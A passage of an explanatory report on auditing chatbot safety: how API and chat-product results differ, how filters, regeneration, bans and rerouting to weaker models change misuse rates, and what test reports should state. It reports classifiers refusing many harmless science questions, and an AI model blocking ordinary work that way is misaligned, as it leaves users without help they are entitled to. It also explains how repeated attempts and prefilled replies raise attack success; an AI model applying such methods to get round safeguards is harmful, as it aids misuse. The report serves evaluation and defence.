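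ChatGPT is the only product with a clear gap, and the cause is uncertain. The researchers tested GPT-5.3 through the API, but the chat product mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the more capable GPT-5.5. The chat product's better result could come from added safeguards, the change of model or both. The cause may not matter to users, who had the same product either way, but it matters a great deal to testers who want to predict the product's behaviour from an API result.

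Meta AI's low rate of 5% depended on a filter that blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly in reaction to harmless opening messages rather than the harmful requests that came later. The filter may therefore block many ordinary users too and make the product much less useful, but the audit didn't measure how often this would happen.

In 27% of the combinations of goal, language, product and surface, at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. The attacker wrote new messages for each attempt, so both the attacker and the product contributed to this variation.

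When Google released a new version of Gemini Flash during the audit, the team repeated the API tests. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but results in individual categories changed sharply. Successful attempts on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

The attack success rates are less exact than they appear in the table, because the goals vary in severity and each category contains only a few attempts. The researchers also reached the APIs through OpenRouter, a broker that may send a request to the model's developer or to another company that hosts the model. Kirgis and colleagues used the same broker, so in both studies some of the "API" behaviour might differ from that of the developer's own API.

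### The results side by side

All six audits found some difference between surfaces, but they don't agree on which one is safer.

| Audit | What it measured | Surface with the better result | Memory and tools in the chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy and flattery | API | Off; Gemini told not to search |
| Encarnación and colleagues | Accuracy on bias and safety questions | API, except on SafetyBench with search on | Logged out; search both on and off |
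| Kirgis and colleagues | Encouragement of delusions | Chat product for GPT-4o; no clear difference in harmful behaviour for GPT-5 | Temporary chats without memory |
| Cantor and colleagues | Direct answers about suicide | Chat product on high-risk questions | Memory off where possible |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Moderation of sensitive statements | Chat product stricter according to most judges, with weak agreement | New chats; browser data cleared |
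| Steel and colleagues | Harmful help for a persistent user | Chat product for ChatGPT; no clear difference for Gemini or Claude | New accounts |

Much of the disagreement comes from the audits measuring different things. The API was more accurate and flattered users less, while the chat product was usually more careful with dangerous subjects. A company may add instructions and filters for suicide or violence that don't reduce flattery. Anthropic's tests also found that the claude.ai prompt helped with some subjects and not with others.

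Gemini fits this pattern poorly. Its chat product answered questions about suicide more directly than its API did and offered no measurable protection against the simulated misuser. The size and direction of the gap between API and chat product depend on the company as well as the subject, so a correction measured on ChatGPT can't be applied to another product.

Nearly all of the audits turned off memory or started with an empty account, so they didn't test how an assistant behaves after months of saved notes. None tested what happens when a user uploads a harmful request as a file, edits an earlier message or presses regenerate. These choices make the comparison fairer but remove much of what distinguishes a product from an API.

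The audits also did not give the API user all the control that an API allows, such as the ability to rewrite the model's earlier replies, which was the weakness Microsoft had reported. The simulated misuser in Steel and colleagues' audit tried to persuade the model through conversation on both the API and the chat product. A real misuser could choose the one that offers more control, so the published gaps may understate the advantage of using an API.

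### Auditing a live product from outside

The simplest solution would be an official way to send test questions to the chat product automatically. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), OpenAI doesn't offer direct API access to the replies people get on ChatGPT's website. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues note that special access for researchers is rare and that companies don't share their moderation decisions. An auditor often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

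Instead of testing the real chatbot by hand, auditors can build a copy by combining the API with the product's system prompt. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) compares the two approaches. A copy is faster and probably cheaper to test, but it's unlikely to be faithful if the auditor doesn't know the system prompt. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since adding the circulated prompts left the accuracy gap almost unchanged.

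Testing the real product is slow. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate their website tests, but the sites blocked the software, so they entered every question by hand. Cantor and colleagues automated their tests, and the results showed nearly the same pattern as 330 manual replies, so automation doesn't necessarily distort the results. But it may break a company's terms of service, which can discourage other teams from repeating an audit.

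Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the sites or triggering their bot defences. That pace works for a benchmark with five runs per question. At that pace, trying each of 500 harmful requests 1,000 times would take about 10,000 hours, or more than a year. The company would probably suspend the accounts long before the test finished, and the product would have changed several times by then.

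Audits need to be run and published quickly because both Kirgis and colleagues and Steel and colleagues saw large changes within months. An audit that takes a year describes a product that has since changed. Even the newest of these six studies, published in October 2026, tested models from the previous March.

Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer an API version that reproduces the chat product as closely as possible, while Encarnación and colleagues suggest that developers or governments provide stable facilities for testing both APIs and chat products. To test for misuse, auditors would need such access to include the product's filters and any model switching, and they would need an exemption from account bans. They would then have to measure the effect of bans separately, because bans also help protect the real product.

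## When a model's test result holds for a product

A model's test result is evidence about any product built on that model, but anyone who relies on the result needs to account for every difference between the test and the product.

Palia and colleagues divide that argument into three parts and want testers to report each separately. Risk inheritance is whether the product has the model's weakness. Mitigation effectiveness is how much of the resulting harm the product's controls prevent. Evidence transfer is whether the number measured on the model is still informative about the product.

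If a model follows hidden instructions in 3% of test documents, an assistant built on it will probably follow some too, but the 3% rate may not hold for the documents real users upload. Requiring the user's approval for outgoing email could prevent much of the damage.

To argue that a model's test result holds for a product, a tester has to list what is the same in the test and the product and what is different, and explain how each difference could affect the result. For example, a new system prompt can change how often the model refuses requests, but a new colour scheme can't plausibly do so. The tester should also say which later changes would require a new test.

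### Which way the error goes

An attacker chooses among strategies, and each strategy s has some chance p(s) of working. If S is the set of strategies available, the best possible chance is:

max p(s), for s in S

This maximum can't rise when a product removes strategies or fall when it adds new ones, so the direction of the error is often clear even when nobody has measured its size.

| What the product does | Example | The bare-model figure, used as an estimate for the product |
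|---|---|---|
| Removes something the test allowed | Users can't write the model's replies | Too high |
| Adds a feature the test lacked | Regeneration, file upload, memory | Too low |
| Adds safeguards | An output filter, account bans | Too high, for the same number of attempts |
| Sends some requests to another model | A weaker model answers questions about biology | Too high for dangerous abilities; too high or too low for the rate of harmful replies |

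The rule about the maximum applies to an attacker who knows the best strategy. Testers try only some strategies, so their figure may be below the true maximum for the set-up they tested. If they were allowed to use prefills but used them badly, a product without prefills could still be less safe than the test suggested.

In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5, the investigator could insert replies in the model's name, which a chat product doesn't allow. The scores for inserted replies therefore overstate the risk on claude.ai, but not on the API. A company that offers both can't use the lower figure to describe its whole service, because someone intent on misuse can choose either.

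Added features cause the opposite error, and sometimes a test of the bare model gives no result that could be adjusted for them. The internal service that linked different users' ChatGPT containers was outside the model, so no refusal rate could have predicted the leak. When a failure does involve the model, who controls the feature also matters. A misuser can ignore a memory function that doesn't help, but an outsider who plants a note benefits from the function because the victim has left it on.

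An attacker can't avoid some of the things a product adds to the model. For example, everyone on a chat site gets the company's system prompt, so the prompt could make the product either safer or less safe than the bare model. The tests on claude.ai found that the prompt usually made it safer, but how much safer varied widely by subject.

### A filter and twenty tries

A hypothetical example shows how a safeguard and a convenience feature can work against each other. A model gives way on 5% of single attempts at a harmful request. The product adds an output filter that stops 90% of those harmful replies, which leaves 0.5%. The product also has a regenerate button. If a user presses it until there have been 20 attempts, and all the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

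1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 ≈ 9.5%

That is almost twice the original 5%. The crossover comes at the eleventh attempt.

The filter is still useful. Without it, 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time, so it prevents most of the harm at an equal number of attempts. But the 5% from a single-attempt test is not an upper limit on the success rate in a product that allows many attempts.

The 9.5% also assumes that each attempt's outcome is independent of the others. The model might instead always comply with the same 5% of requests and never with the rest. Likewise, the filter might always stop the same 90% of requests and never the rest. The table shows the chance of success within 20 attempts under each combination, assuming that the filter is no better or worse at stopping the requests with which the model complies.

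| | Filter decides afresh each time | Filter always decides the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides afresh each time | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| Model always decides the same way | 4.4% | 0.5% |

All four products would have the same 0.5% rate in a single-attempt test. To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat each request and record separately what the model did and what the filter did. The table also assumes the user never rewords the request.

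Account bans change the result again. If the company closes an account the first time the filter stops a reply, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and a 4.5% chance of a ban. The user has a 6.4% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, and at most a 10% chance no matter how many attempts they make.

If a single alarm closes an account, an honest user who sends 1,000 harmless messages through a filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a 63% chance of losing the account. Companies therefore have reason to wait for several alarms, which gives people who misuse the model more attempts.

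### When another model answers

Claude Fable 5 shows how rerouting can cause confusion. When it was released in June 2026, requests that its classifiers flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as suspected distillation attempts, went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

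What happened to a flagged request depended on the product. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic, the API blocked the request by default and returned a reason. Developers could then retry with another model, or they could turn on an automatic fallback. A request to Fable could therefore get an answer from Fable, an answer from Opus or no answer.

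*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how outside testers handled answers from Opus when scoring Fable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, included them in Fable's score. Vals AI, which also runs benchmarks, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test because Anthropic required everything sent to the model to be retained for 30 days.

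The largest reported gap was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The drop came from how refusals were scored, not from a lack of knowledge. Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA among the four benchmarks that the fallback to Opus mainly affected.

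The 37.6-point gap represents about 74 questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. If Fable was right on about 94% of the questions it answered, it must have refused roughly 41% of the test. These were ordinary exam questions, so the classifiers were blocking many harmless questions about science.

The 94.1% score measures what the underlying model can do, the 93.18% score measures the service a customer gets with the fallback on, and the 55.56% score measures the API with its default setting. GPQA isn't a misuse test, but three such scores on a test of dangerous knowledge would differ in the same way. The underlying model's score is the relevant one for estimating what a thief could do with stolen weights.

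An overall average can hide the effect of refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's general index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the tasks were in the restricted subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, which is the share of sessions in ordinary use.

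The difficulty continued with later models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in a benchmark called SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with that help and 10.69% (28 tasks) if those 195 tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 42% of the tasks it handled alone, while the success rate was 16% on tasks where other models helped. Those tasks may have been harder, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of switching models.

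In long tasks, the switch can also happen partway through. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis and found that the model might refuse well into a task. One model can therefore plan the work and another finish it, and readers can't tell from a single score which model was responsible for a success or a harmful step.

For misuse, the product's rate depends on both models. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the classifiers reroute, a the rate at which the stronger model helps with the remaining requests, and b the rate at which the weaker model helps with the rerouted ones. The overall rate of harmful replies is:

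(1 − r) × a + r × b

In a hypothetical product, 80% of harmful requests are rerouted to a weaker model, which helps with 5% of them, while the stronger model helps with 2% of the rest. The product then helps with 4.4% of harmful requests overall. If the stronger model would have helped with 2% of all the requests, rerouting has more than doubled the number of harmful replies. Those replies may be less dangerous, though, because most of them come from a less capable model. If the weaker model is already public, a misuser gains nothing by reaching it through the product.

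Anthropic tested the combined system in June by rerunning part of its automated audit with Fable's classifiers and fallback active. It ran about 440 investigations per model, using only scenarios that tried to elicit misuse. More than half of the conversations with Fable involved a fallback to Opus. Fable appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8, which had its own classifiers in the test, so rerouting didn't make the product worse the way it did in the invented figures. Anthropic calls the test lightweight, and the investigator was limited to 50 actions.

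### The case for testing bare models

None of this makes tests of bare models a poor substitute for the real thing. For some purposes they are the better instrument.

Researchers test bare models partly because a chat site doesn't offer the same control or scale. With a bare model, they can fix the temperature, the number of attempts and the judge, then change one of them and see what happens. Encarnación and colleagues criticise testing only through APIs, but they acknowledge that it allows standardised comparisons on a large scale.

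Testing a fixed set of weights is also more repeatable, because the result stays valid for those weights, while a product's score can become outdated within weeks. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and re-released it about three weeks after launch with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor then measured a score of 54.8% on its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points lower than in June. It attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. An API name is a weaker guarantee that the model being tested is unchanged, since GPT-5's behaviour changed sharply between two audits that used the same name.

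Tests of a bare model can also give warning before a product exists. In one of Anthropic's exercises, six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken people without AI an average of 72.5 working days. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist.

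Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, and the task was beneficial. But the result suggested that the model could substitute for rare expertise, which would also help someone planning an attack. Anthropic called the result the strongest single signal about the risk of new biological weapons and released Fable with broad restrictions on biology. A test of the finished product would have measured the effect of those restrictions but couldn't have shown that they were needed.

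A bare model's weaknesses matter for every product built on it, and some people may use the model with few protections. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to the model's biological abilities without its protections, for example by stealing the weights. Product filters would not help in that case, and the bare model's test result would apply directly.

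These arguments support using bare-model tests to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are good enough. Palia and colleagues make a similar distinction. A single confirmed case of usable help with a chemical weapon may justify restricting a model, even if nobody knows how often the model gives such help. Approving a product requires evidence about that product, including the people who will use it and the attacks the test left out.

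### Official guidance and proposals for outside audits

Governments have begun to standardise tests of language models, starting with automated benchmarks, which are the easiest kind to control. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

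NIST says automated benchmarks are useful when time, expertise or money is short, but can't meet every objective. CAISI expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. It also asked for comments on when benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods, which is close to the question of when a model's test result holds for a product.

In July 2026 an international network of government AI testing bodies published best practices for automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The document does not cover the interpretation of results or safeguard and red-team testing, in which people or programs attack a system to find weaknesses. It lists refusal testing among the exclusions. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, such as the design of the software around the model. An evaluator could follow the document closely and still have no official advice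 on whether a refusal rate applies to a chat product.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns the most capable models. Companies that sign the code agree to match their tests to the abilities of likely misusers and to the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools it will have. If a company relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, it must also test how well the safeguard works and whether people can get around it. These duties fall on the model's provider, which may know little about the products other companies build with the model.

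A company can follow such rules and still be the only one able to check its results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims with secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length at the lowest to continuous verification at the highest, which should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

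With that access, an auditor could see which model answered a request, which filter stopped it and what the system prompt contained. But publishing a detailed account of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. Palia and colleagues suggest publishing the methods and overall results while authorised reviewers see the sensitive material.

### What a report on a product would have to state

A reader can judge how far a safety figure applies only if the tester describes the product that was tested. The table lists the minimum description for a misuse test.

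| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Whether regeneration, editing, file upload, memory, search and other tools were on | Each can give an attacker another route or more attempts |
| Conversation history | Whether the provider or the user's software holds it, and whether the user can alter the model's replies | A user who can alter the replies can put words in the model's mouth |
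| Attempt budget | The number of tries per request, fixed in advance, and whether the attacker could adapt | In the filter example, 0.5% becomes 9.5% after 20 independent tries |
| Safeguards | Which filters and account bans were active, and any exemption for the testers | An exempt account can keep trying after a real one would be closed |
| Other models | How often another model answered, and how the tester scored refusals | Fable 5 scored 93% or 56% on the same questions |
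| Version and date | The model, the system prompt and the filters, as far as the tester knows them, and the days of the test | Fable 5 lost about 10 points on APEX-SWE after a change of classifier |
| Judge | What counted as success, and who or what decided | Judges can disagree widely about the same replies |

Ulurmak and Kurban also call for evaluations tied to a fixed version. Outsiders who can't identify the version can still give the date and say what they don't know.

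Palia and colleagues offer a longer template with 13 groups of entries, which can be answered "not assessed" or "withheld". Users first state the decision the evidence is meant to support and the exact claim that would justify it. They finish with the narrowest claim the evidence supports, the questions it leaves open, and the product changes that would require a new review. The template is untested, and its creators warn that it could become a formality if organisations reward people for filling it in rather than for sound reasoning.

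A tester could report a result and its conditions in one paragraph. In an invented example, a chat product tested between 1 and 5 December 2026 gave at least one harmful reply to 12 of 500 requests when each was regenerated up to 20 times. File upload was on, memory was off, and the provider held the conversation history. The output filter was active, the company had exempted the test accounts from bans, and two trained people checked every reply that an automatic judge had flagged. The test didn't cover reworded requests, requests inside files, or users with several months of saved memories. A reader could then see that the 2.4% result applies to persistent users who don't change their wording, and that it would need checking again after the next change to the filter.
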